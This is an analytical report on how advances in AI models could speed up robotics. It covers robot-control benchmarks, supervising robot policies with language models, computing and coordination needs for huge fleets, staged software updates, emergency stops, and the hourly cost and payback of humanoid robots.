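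Those figures include the failures. With one success in ten attempts, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground projects that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. The whole saving would come from failing less often, and any fall in computing prices would lower the cost further. At the older, slower pace, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks. Today's data can't rule out either result, and the two results have very different implications for employers.

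The index also provides a more direct test of whether gains in robot control come from better *general* AI. Across 21 language models, those better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and this gap changes little after also adjusting for general intelligence.

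| New version | Coding scores, average percentile | Gain in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points |

Google's model improved much more at coding than at robotics. Playground believes some labs have begun to train their general models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, general intelligence alone would improve robot control much more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The fast forecasts could still come true, because the company with the largest jump needed less than three months between versions. But labs would have to keep spending money and effort on robot training, and that training would have to work for harder tasks.

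### Steering the robot directly

The simplest way for better AI to help is to control robots directly. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, expects this to happen very fast. According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), he thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on command by late 2026 or 2027, and that GPT-7 might solve the problem of robot intelligence outright. One researcher whom Williams interviewed thought a single large model could both reason and control movement well, but another pointed out that GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is far too large to run inside a robot, which would still need a smaller model in case its connection failed.

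A compromise is to let the language model supervise a fast policy. The joint team tried several versions of this on RoboDojo, using GPT-6 Astra and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. The team paid about a dollar per million tokens, which are short pieces of text.

| Who controls the robot | Success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The fast policy alone | 7% | None |
| The language model alone | 16% | 2.6 million |
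| The language model sets goals and the policy carries them out | 6% | 0.4 million |
| The language model checks the policy's moves, four at a time | 26% | 2.8 million |
| The language model checks moves after studying demonstrations | 54% | 19.3 million |

Good goals didn't help when the policy couldn't carry them out. The two models worked well together only when the language model could correct individual movements, which requires frequent calls to it. When the fast policy can already make the movements, supervision can require far fewer calls. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a combination of GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 that succeeded 79% of the time on a different benchmark, which tests memory. Each attempt took fewer than four calls to the language model and about 81 seconds, because a third, smaller model detected when each step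 was complete.

This approach needs no new robots and little or no new data, so it could spread faster than the two below. Many robots can also test a new model at once. But each arm moves no faster than before, a dropped glass stays broken, and a person has to reset the scene after many failures.

### Writing the software that steers it

A slow, expensive language model can still be very useful if what it builds runs fast. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), one AI agent writes small programs for actions such as picking up an object or pushing a button, and another chooses which to run. Each program has to pass a test before the robot can use it, and the first agent revises any that fail later. The robot no longer has to wait for a large model to work out every small movement. When GPT-6 Astra chose each movement itself, putting a block in a bowl took two and a half minutes on average.

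The AI can also produce training data. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a frontier model that studies five successful demonstrations, then operates a small robot arm by itself, checks whether it has succeeded and records the time and cost. A fast policy can learn from the successful recordings. Based on Playground's figures for the hardest tasks, 1,000 successful demonstrations would cost $115,000 in computing and take 500 hours of robot time, or about two days with ten robots working round the clock. People could probably record demonstrations of most tasks for less money today. But if the success rate rises as Playground projects, the cost would fall to about $12,000, and no human operators would be needed.

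Robots could also train in simulation. 机器之心 reports that a researcher gave GPT-6 Astra camera images and movement data from a real robot, and the model calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties. This produced a working simulation that could replay the robot's movements. In principle, an AI could build thousands of these simulations and write the reward (the rule that scores the robot's attempts) for each one. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, each faster than real time.

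Someone still has to test the resulting policy on real robots, because simulators model friction and small contacts poorly. Testing takes longer as robots improve, because rarer failures take more trials to find. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. XDOF's six test stations run 480 trials a day, so they would need about six days to test one task and 17 years to test a thousand. With 6,000 stations, testing a thousand tasks would take about six days. Trials and data collection happen in real time, but a company with enough robots can do almost all of them in parallel.

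### Designing better hardware

Better AI could also design better robots. OpenAI's examples of GPT-6 Astra's work included a 3D model of a car transmission, and robot joints also need gears. An AI could propose hundreds of finger designs in a day and simulate the stress on each. A factory would then have to make the parts, and a technician would have to assemble them and test how long they last.

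Wear tests are much harder to speed up than trials of a policy. Testing a hundred hands for one day each can reveal early faults, but it can't show what happens to a tendon in its fourth month. Engineers can run a hand faster than in normal use. At the pace of the longest test described earlier, 400,000 cycles in 90 hours, a hand would reach a million cycles in just over nine days, but the hand in that test was opening and closing empty. A million grasps at the pace of warehouse work, with real loads, heat and dirt, would take about 16 weeks.

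Suppose each new version of a hand takes two weeks to design, four weeks to manufacture and 16 weeks to test. An AI that eliminated the design time would make the cycle only about 10% faster, cutting it from 22 weeks to 20. The larger benefit would come from testing 50 designs in each cycle instead of one or two, and from predicting wear so accurately that engineers could skip some tests. AI is therefore likely to improve the control of existing robots well before it produces a much more durable hand.

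### From benchmarks to workplaces

Jim Fan, who leads robotics at Nvidia, said that replacing the model in his lab's software with GPT-6 Astra raised all its benchmark scores to about 99% overnight, according to 徐. More realistic tests have produced much lower scores. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid on household and light industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and was perfect at playing a toy piano. But no model put any laundry in the washing machine, and across 90 attempts only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

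Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public in late November, sets tasks from ten real workplaces, such as making milk tea and working a cash register. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The test may hide some progress, since a robot that nearly finished a task and one that never started would both score zero. But it shows that high scores on older benchmarks don't reliably predict whether a robot can run a tea counter.

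Videos are an even worse guide, but Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that outsiders have little else to go on because they can't try the robots themselves. Real workplaces give better evidence but are hard to compare. *RoboArena* (2025) lists difficulties such as recreating the same layout and lighting in different places and allowing for small differences between robots of the same model.

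The joint team proposes future tests that state what a person needs, such as breakfast before leaving for work, and give the robot no demonstrations. The clock would keep running while the AI thinks. The tests would also check whether the robot does things nobody mentioned, like closing the fridge, which GPT-6 Astra left open for almost eight minutes in the team's simulated home. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a simpler test with real equipment. An operator fills a box with items and presses start, and the testers measure the robot by the standards of a production line. None of the models in its first results was close to ready for production, though they were dedicated robot policies, not the latest language models.

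The most convincing evidence would come from robots that already work for paying customers. A company could install a new model in half of its robots, leave everything else unchanged, and count the finished items, interventions and damaged goods in both halves. The packing robot described earlier handles 165 items an hour. Suppose the new model raised its success rate from 99% to 99.9%. With 50 robots in each half working 20 hours a day, the old model would fail about 11,500 times a week and the new one about 1,150 times, so a week would be enough to see the difference. To show that the new model also helps with unfamiliar work, the company would have to repeat the test on jobs neither model had practised.

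## Can one system run millions of robots at the same time?

One company could probably run millions of robots with shared software, but not from a single central computer, because each robot must make some decisions itself within thousandths of a second. A data centre hundreds of kilometres away can make the decisions that can wait. Amazon already has more than a million robots in its warehouses, although most only carry shelves and parcels.

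### Which decisions can wait

When a humanoid robot starts to tip over, it falls faster the further it leans. If we model the robot as a weight on a pole, one metre above the floor, a one-degree lean barely changes in the first tenth of a second, but it reaches 2.5 degrees after half a second and more than 11 degrees after a full second. The robot has even less time to react when an object slips from its grip, because the object falls half a millimetre in a hundredth of a second and five centimetres in a tenth.

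A robot therefore needs fast onboard control to keep its balance and grip. Figure's Helix 02, the model that emptied the dishwasher, adjusts balance and contact 1,000 times a second, using targets that a policy sends 200 times a second.

A policy that predicts action chunks can run further from the robot. π0.7 is trained to handle a 240-millisecond delay. The model's computing takes 38 to 127 milliseconds of that, which leaves 113 to 202 for the network. A signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 km and back in about 10 milliseconds, so within a continent distance is a minor problem, and crowded wireless networks are a bigger one.

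The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Layer | What it decides | Delay it tolerates | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and balance control | Motor currents, footing, grip force | A few milliseconds | On the robot |
| Policy | The next second or so of movement | Up to about a quarter of a second | On the robot or in a data centre in the region |
| Planning | The next step of the job | Usually seconds | In a data centre |
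| Allocation | Which robot does which job | Seconds to minutes | In the building or in a data centre |

How long a robot can wait for its next instruction depends on the job. A robot sorting laundry can wait ten seconds, but one frying an egg may not be able to.

If the network drops and a new chunk of instructions fails to arrive, a robot with π0.7's settings can follow the rest of the old chunk for another 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, but the images behind those instructions are increasingly out of date. It then has to stop or switch to a smaller onboard model. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid has to keep balancing while it waits, and a delivery robot may be in the middle of a road.

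Some robots are already controlled from the cloud. Physical Intelligence reports that most early users of its online service, in places from Japan to Switzerland, ran their robots this way, though some had trouble with their network connections.

### How many chips would a billion robots need?

The number of data-centre chips a fleet needs is

chips = robots × computing time per chunk / time between chunks

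Physical Intelligence's π0.6 reportedly takes 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk. If each robot needs one new chunk a second, a chip can serve at most 16 robots, and a billion robots working at once need 63 million chips. The table shows the results under different assumptions. The last two rows are based on the assumption that computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Model | Time per chunk | New chunk every | Robots per chip | Chips for a billion robots |
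|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, simplest version | 38 ms | 1 s | 26 | 38 million |
| π0.6 | 63 ms | 1 s | 16 | 63 million |
| π0.7, simplest version | 38 ms | 0.5 s | 13 | 76 million |
| π0.7, with memory and goal pictures | 127 ms | 0.5 s | 4 | 254 million |
| 14 billion parameters | 176 ms | 1 s | 6 | 176 million |
| 62 billion parameters | 781 ms | 1 s | 1.3 | 781 million |

One chunk a second is a generous assumption, because π0.7 replaces its chunks two or three times as often. The fourth row also leaves out the computing needed to draw the goal pictures. The image generator uses four chips for 1.25 seconds out of every four seconds, which averages 1.25 chips per robot. A billion robots that used it constantly would need 1.25 billion chips for the pictures alone, several times as many as for the movements.

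Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. In October 2026 it found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at that pace, it will be equivalent to about 38 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 590 million at the end of 2029. A billion robots that each needed as much computing power as π0.6 does would use about a tenth of that 2029 total. If they used a model with 62 billion parameters instead, the whole total would not be enough.

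These estimates could be several times too high, because they assume that a chip handles one robot's request at a time. A chip can usually serve more robots by processing their requests in batches, though each robot may wait slightly longer. But a fleet also needs spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns.

Developers are also making smaller models more capable. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that ranked first on the RoboLab-120 robotics leaderboard. The model has less than half as many parameters as the previous best open model and runs up to four times as fast. Other developers are choosing larger models, such as NVIDIA's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters and predicts future camera views alongside movements.

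A small enough model can run on the robot itself. The company Multiverse Computing shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 60%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The smaller version runs on a cheap robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. It scored 31% on one benchmark, compared with 21% for the original. A billion robots would still need a billion such computers, but electronics companies already make more than a billion smartphones a year. A robot with its own computer also keeps working when the network fails. But the computer drains the battery, and the owner may have to buy a new computer to run a larger model.

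If robots ran a small model on board and used the cloud for one chunk in ten, the π0.6 example would need about six million data-centre chips instead of 63 million. Computing power is therefore unlikely to hold back the first hundred million robots, unless useful work requires very large models or constant image generation.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon is the best evidence that a company can coordinate robots at very large scale. It deployed its millionth robot in 2025, but most of the fleet is made up of simple machines. The Robot Report describes Hercules, which lifts up to 567 kg of stock, Titan, which carries twice as much, and Pegasus, which has a conveyor for single packages. These robots' destinations change all the time, but their movements are much simpler than those needed to fold a shirt.

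Robots that run on a large learned model are a tiny part of Amazon's robot fleet. Amazon's FAR-1, from December 2026, has 62 billion parameters and runs about 500 robots in production. Amazon plans to increase that number tenfold in 2027, to about 5,000, or half a percent of the fleet. By the estimate above, 5,000 robots would need roughly 4,000 chips, which Amazon could easily supply. Getting the robots to do enough useful work to justify that computing power would be harder.

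*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinated several robotic arms. Four months later Amazon was no longer using it in its warehouses, although it kept the underlying technology. A company that can direct thousands of carriers may still be unable to make a few arms work together profitably.

### Why traffic gets harder

When Amazon bought the warehouse-robot company Kiva, a typical Kiva customer had about 250 robots. Joey Durham, a research manager at Amazon Robotics, recalled in an article on amazoncloud.cn that one Amazon warehouse seemed to need more than 8,000. "There just was not enough room for them all," he said. Amazon had to reduce congestion so that fewer robots could do the work.

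Congestion is still a problem in large automated warehouses. Researchers at MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic found that coordination, rather than the robots' abilities, now limits how much these warehouses can handle, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Eyes Delivery Robots as MIT Tackles Warehouse Bottlenecks*. Their software learns which robots to prioritize as a jam begins to form and reroutes others.

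Finding the best routes is difficult because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of robots. Suppose each robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait. Two robots have about 95 trillion possible plans for their next ten steps, and ten robots have about 10⁷⁰. Many of these plans contain collisions, but a computer can't check them all. *Average Case Constant Factor Time and Distance Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2017) cites results suggesting that no efficient method can always find the best plan. Those results don't rule out efficient methods that find a nearly optimal plan.

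Khan and Durham (2026), in *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges*, solved an easier version of the problem, in which the robots are interchangeable. Every target must be reached, but any robot can go to any of them. The planner therefore doesn't have to track individual robots, only whether some robot moves between each pair of neighbouring cells at each time step. On a grid of 22,500 cells over 30 steps, this gives about 3.4 million variables.

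The planner looks for the cheapest set of moves that meets three conditions:

- Any robot that enters a cell must leave it or wait there.
- No cell ever holds more than one robot.
- Every target has a robot at the end.

Fast methods for such problems can assign fractions of a robot, such as half a robot to each of two routes. Khan and Durham proved that this problem always has a best plan that uses only whole robots, and that standard software can find it without a lengthy search.

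Exact planning still takes a long time on a large floor, so they also developed an approximation. They adapted a problem that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in the 1930s, the problem of working out how gas particles most probably moved between two observations. Treating the robots as gas particles produces a rough map of the routes they are likely to take. The planner discards the unlikely moves, then solves the exact problem with those that remain. For the largest fleet, it kept 40% of the moves.

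| Robots | Time for an exact plan | Time for an approximate plan | Extra cost of the approximate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 15 s | 4 s | 8.0% |
| 500 | 132 s | 26 s | 5.9% |
| 1,125 | 478 s | 67 s | 6.5% |

Users can blur the map more to compute routes faster, but the routes get worse. In separate tests with 500 robots, planning with a sharp map took 48 seconds and produced routes 2.3% worse than the best plan. Planning with a very blurred map took about half as long, but the routes were 17% worse.

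*Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) presents the method as a way to plan near-optimal routes for a whole warehouse. The times in the table come from a 2022 MacBook. If a robot takes one second to cross a cell, 1,125 robots would carry out a 30-step plan in half a minute, which is less time than the laptop would need to compute it. A live system would need a faster computer or a shorter plan. It would also have to allow for robots that aren't interchangeable, since a robot carrying a particular shelf must take it to the person who needs it.

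If the trend held far beyond the tests, the laptop would, by a rough estimate, take more than a year to compute one exact plan for a million robots, or about two days for an approximate one. But robots in different buildings can't collide, so each building can be planned separately. About 900 laptops, each planning for 1,125 robots in its own building, would finish their approximate plans in 67 seconds. A fleet can therefore grow almost without limit by adding buildings, although traffic limits how many robots each building can usefully hold.

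Even within a building, a robot may not need data on all the others. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a group of models that predict robot traffic. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, so the models were trained on records of past movements. The model that did best overall takes in data on one robot at a time, along with its 30 nearest neighbours and the nearest cells and objects. It has 97 million parameters, and it beat an 840-million-parameter model that covers every robot on the floor, except at predicting when events would happen.

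DeepFleet has made Amazon's fleet 10% more efficient by helping to assign tasks and steer robots around congestion. Since the best version uses only information about a robot's surroundings, the computing needed for each robot should stay about the same as the floor gets larger. Many general-purpose robots would have less trouble with traffic, because a robot cleaning a house, for example, would rarely meet another. But a thousand humanoids in a factory would face much the same problem as Amazon's warehouse robots.

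### One lesson, or one fault, for every robot

Shared software can give every compatible robot a new skill within hours, and a large fleet gathers experience of rare problems quickly. If each robot has a certain kind of jam once in ten years, a million robots have it about 270 times a day, which may be enough to train a policy to clear it.

Companies already pool experience this way. Ambi Robotics trained its PRIME-1 model on more than 20 million images from its parcel-sorting machines. Robots of different designs may also be able to share experience. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a model that customers use over the internet to control two-armed robots that were not in its training data, without providing new demonstrations.

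But robots with the same software also have the same faults. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into the scene of a fire hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard, and a remote operator had to guide it out backwards. *Zoox Issues Recall After Heavy Smoke* (Gil, 2026) reports that after this one incident, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis.

The staffing estimates for human supervision would also be too low if many robots failed at once. One person might look after 180 reliable robots if they get stuck at different times. But if a bad update stopped all 180 at once and each needed two minutes of help, the last would be stopped for six hours.

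Staged updates reduce this risk. The developer installs new software on a small part of the fleet, compares its failures with those of the old version, and gradually extends it to more robots. If something goes wrong, the developer restores the old version.

Suppose an update causes one serious accident for every 10,000 hours of work. If a billion robots received it at once, it would cause 100,000 accidents an hour. A trial on 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would produce about three accidents in 36 hours on average, which gives a 95% chance of revealing the fault in that time. If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the same trial would take about four years to reveal it, yet the full fleet would have 100 accidents an hour. To find it in 36 hours, the developer would need a later stage with about a million robots. Even that stage would miss a fault that appeared only in unusual conditions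 that none of the test robots met, such as heavy smoke.

Staged updates offer little protection against attackers, who don't have to follow the developer's schedule. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots. It let someone nearby take control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Robots can reject software that lacks the maker's digital signature, and owners can divide a fleet so that no single account controls all of it. Running different software in different parts of the fleet also limits the damage from a single flaw, but it loses some of the benefits of shared learning.

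Robots also need a way to stop that doesn't depend on the network or the policy. Factory machines usually have an emergency button with its own safety circuit. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, stopping under control before cutting it, and stopping with the power still on. An immediate cut suits many fixed machines, but it could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. A humanoid may need to put down its load and kneel before the power is cut, using a simple on-board program that can't be changed by updates to the main policy.

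A company might also want a remote command that stops its whole fleet, in case a fault spreads faster than people can reach the robots. But an attacker who gained access to that command could stop every robot at once, including any lifting a patient or driving on a motorway. The command would be safer if it started each robot's own stopping procedure, so that a robot holding a patient would lower them onto the bed before stopping.

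## What would an hour of robot work cost, and how soon could employers use it?

A $30,000 robot would do an hour's worth of human work for about $3 if it lasted three years, rarely needed help and worked as fast as a person. The same work would cost about $47 if the robot lasted one year, often needed help and worked at a quarter of that speed. Several humanoids already sell for less than $30,000, so speed, lifetime and the need for human help now matter more than the purchase price.

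### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A slow robot may need four hours to do what a person does in one. The fair comparison with a wage is therefore the cost per human-equivalent hour:

cost = (P / H + M + E + C + S) / v

Here P is the robot's purchase price and H is the hours it works over its lifetime. M, E, C and S are the hourly costs of maintenance, energy, computing and human supervision, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

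Prices vary widely. The table draws on *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (China Daily, 2026), Binder for the G1, and *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) for the last two entries.

| Humanoid | Price in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | Consumer product |
| Unitree R1 | $4,000 | Unitree's cheapest model |
| Booster K1 | $4,400 | Entry-level |
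| Astribot T1 | $13,300 | Industrial |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | Child-sized |
| EngineAI, basic edition | $26,600 | Full-sized |
| Matrix-3 | $99,000 | Full-sized, with finely controlled hands |

A typical humanoid robot probably costs around $30,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. EngineAI says a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026).

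If a $30,000 robot works 20 hours a day and lasts three years, the hardware costs $1.37 an hour. If it lasts one year, the hardware costs $4.11 an hour. If it lasts one month, a fear Musk raised about Optimus, the hardware costs $50 an hour.

Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, compared with about a tenth for a car, which adds another $1.37 an hour. Replacing the hands alone could cost more. If a pair cost $4,000 and lasted a million grasps, or about 111 days in a busy warehouse, it would add $1.80 an hour.

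Energy hardly matters. Todd puts Optimus's consumption at 0.3 kilowatts, which costs about three cents an hour at US prices.

Computing costs vary the most. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, a policy the size of π0.6, which needs a sixteenth of a chip, would cost 19 cents an hour, and one the size of Amazon's FAR-1 would cost about $2.30. Letting a frontier language model choose every movement would cost about $230 an hour, based on Playground's figure of roughly $11.50 for a three-minute attempt.

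Supervising a robot for an hour costs the helper's hourly wage divided by the number of robots the helper looks after. At a wage of $30, that is $6 with five robots, $1.67 with 18 and 17 cents with 180.

The cost of getting an hour's worth of human work from a robot is the robot's hourly cost divided by its speed relative to a person. Figure's parcel-sorting humanoid worked at about a quarter of a person's speed by one estimate, while Caixin Global (2026) reports that some Chinese humanoids reach up to 85% of human efficiency.

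| Cost per hour of a $30,000 robot | Fast and reliable | Slow | Slow, short-lived and often stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.37 | $1.37 | $4.11 |
| Maintenance | $1.37 | $1.37 | $1.37 |
| Energy | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | $0.19 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Supervision | $0.17 | $1.67 | $6.00 |
| Total per robot hour | $3.13 | $4.63 | $11.70 |
| Speed relative to a person | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
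| Cost per human-equivalent hour | $3.13 | $18.52 | $46.80 |

Halving the price of the slow robot and its maintenance would lower the cost from $18.52 to about $13. Doubling the robot's speed instead would lower the cost to about $9, provided it didn't need more help or wear out sooner.

The formula includes only the hours in which the robot has work to do. In a workplace that runs one eight-hour shift a day, a robot would work 8,760 hours in three years, so its hardware would cost $3.42 an hour instead of $1.37. Driverless taxis have the same problem. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's robotaxis drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of driving almost two.

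### How Todd gets below a dollar

Todd started from humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. He then applied an experience curve, the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by a share L, the cost after n doublings is

starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

Todd assumed that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, which is the figure for solar power and a middle value between estimates of 5% and 40% for other industries. A thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings, which would reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. That is about $10,000.

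He assumed that such a robot would work 24 hours a day for three years. The hardware would then cost 38 cents an hour, maintenance another 38 and electricity 3. Based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model, he thought computing might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expected that to fall by two-thirds each year. After six years, computing would cost about one cent an hour, bringing the total to 80 cents.

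Todd also considered a cheaper robot. A humanoid contains perhaps a tenth of the materials in a car, so he estimated that it might eventually cost $1,000, then doubled that because parts for fine movement are hard to make. At $2,000 per robot, an hour of work would cost about 20 cents in total.

The result depends heavily on the experience curve. The second column of results starts from $46,000, Morgan Stanley's estimate of the average price in 2025, according to Chan.

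| Fall in cost per doubling | After ten doublings from $100,000 | After ten doublings from $46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $27,500 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $16,000 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $4,900 |
| 40% | $600 | $280 |

Unitree's accounts seem at first to support a steep curve. Its average humanoid sold for about 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, a fall of 72%. But China Daily also gives the average production cost, which fell only from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, or 15%. Cheaper production therefore explains less than 3% of the drop in price. The rest came out of Unitree's margin on each robot, which was 88% in 2023 and 63% in 2025 by these figures. (eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that margins improved to nearly 60%, presumably for the whole company, which also makes four-legged robots.)

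Unitree and AgiBot together sold roughly a thousand humanoids at most in 2024 and about ten thousand more than that in 2025, according to The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026). If Unitree's total output rose at least tenfold while its costs fell 15%, its costs fell by 5% or less each time total output doubled. This is rough evidence, because Unitree changed its range of models in that time and later robots may do more.

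Morgan Stanley's forecasts also imply that the price falls by about 5% each time the total number of humanoids doubles. It expects the average price to fall to $21,000 by 2050, when it thinks a billion humanoids could be in use. That is about 14 doublings from today's total.

The curve is this shallow partly because many of the parts are already cheap. An analyst told China Daily that carmakers' suppliers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and reducers. Carmakers already buy these parts in huge numbers, so doubling the number of robots doesn't double the suppliers' experience. Suppose half of a robot's cost stays fixed and the other half falls 20% each time the number of robots doubles. After ten doublings, the robot still costs 55% of its original cost.

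A fall of 5–10% per doubling is therefore easier to justify for the whole robot than 20%, although hands and other specialised parts may become cheaper faster. Todd's $10,000 may still be about right, because his starting price was too high. Unitree already builds its average humanoid for around $9,000, but those robots are often small and can't yet do most jobs, and better hands and joints would raise the cost.

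The exact price makes little difference to his conclusion. Even if the cost never fell below $30,000, his other assumptions would still give about $2.30 an hour, far below wages in rich countries. The weak assumptions are that the robot works at human speed, around the clock for three years, with nobody supervising it.

### Can a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an hour. Running continuously, it does $720 worth of work a day and earns back its price in 42 days. The arithmetic is correct if the robot fully replaces a person and costs nothing to run.

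At a quarter of human speed and 20 hours a day, the robot does only $150 worth of work a day, so the payback takes 200 days. Adding the slow robot's running costs from the table makes it almost a year. In general,

payback in hours = P / (v × wage − running costs per hour)

The table assumes that the supervisor earns the same wage as the worker whom the robot replaces.

| Speed | Hours a day | Wage | Running costs per hour | Payback |
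|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24 | $30 | None | 42 days |
| A quarter | 20 | $30 | None | 200 days |
| A quarter | 20 | $30 | $3.26 | 354 days |
| Human | 20 | $12 | $2.26 | 154 days |
| A quarter | 20 | $12 | $2.26 | 5.5 years |

A robot that lasts three years would never pay for itself in the final case. This matters for a forecast of billions of robots because most of the world's manual workers earn much less than $30 an hour. Slow robots would make sense first in rich countries and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

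A robot that lasts one month would not pay for itself, even at Binder's wage. At a quarter of human speed, it would do $4,500 worth of work before it wore out. At full human speed, working 24 hours a day, it would do $21,600 worth, still well below its $30,000 cost.

Binder's conclusion is much more robust if robots become fast and durable. Robots that worked at human speed would attract enormous investment whether they paid for themselves in six weeks or six months. His example shows why demand would surge once robots can replace workers, but it isn't evidence of how close they are to doing so.

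### Who buys humanoids now

So far, most buyers want humanoid robots for something other than cheap labour. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's account of the company's stock-market prospectus. In the prospectus, Unitree calls large-scale commercial adoption uncertain and lists endurance, safety and handling varied tasks among the challenges, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chan adds that Chinese state-owned companies placed many of the 2025 orders, for power plants, data centres and entertainment.

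Entertainment also supports a busy rental market. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), a CNN report, describes a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for about $443 a day to draw crowds at exhibitions or help with marriage proposals. At that rate, he recovers the purchase price after 68 days of bookings. The robot earns almost three times as much per day as the quarter-speed robot would save a warehouse, even though its owner calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys". But novelty wears off, and rental prices have begun to fall. AgiBot's rental service starts at $517 a day and includes a human operator, so its customers don't save on labour.

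The same is true of a robot cleaning service in Beijing that Chan describes. The robot sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it. The supervision term in the formula is therefore a full wage, so the robot can't save money however cheap it is.

Factories are building humanoids faster than industry has found profitable work for them. China Daily reports that the data company GGII expected Chinese output to exceed 100,000 in 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that worldwide shipments had reached only about 38,000 by the end of September and that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth. Li (2026) concludes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that production has outrun proven demand, and says in *Part 2* that makers are also cutting prices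 while much of the industry loses money.

Matrix Robotics, however, told Chan that it had about 1,000 orders from customers including coffee chains and hotels, and Yu reports that industrial use is gaining ground. But published order totals rarely distinguish robots that greet hotel guests from robots that replace the cleaning staff.

Weak demand today is consistent with the fast forecasts. Shulman, Todd and Binder expect a sudden, large rise in demand only after robots can do most manual jobs. Sales figures are poor evidence that this point is near, because a maker can sell tens of thousands of humanoids without any of them doing a worker's job.

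### From a working robot to a working site

An employer who buys a capable robot can't necessarily use it the next day. Somebody has to decide which jobs it will do, rearrange the workspace, connect it to the software that tracks orders, train the staff and plan for breakdowns. If this integration cost as much as the robot itself, every payback time in the table above would double.

Amazon's Blue Jay shows how a system can fail at this stage. Amazon announced it in October 2025 as a way to combine three robotic stations into one that could pick, stow and consolidate goods. According to Greenawalt, it went from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier Amazon systems. Engineers tested dozens of prototypes in simulation. At a site in South Carolina, Blue Jay could handle about 75% of the types of items that Amazon stores.

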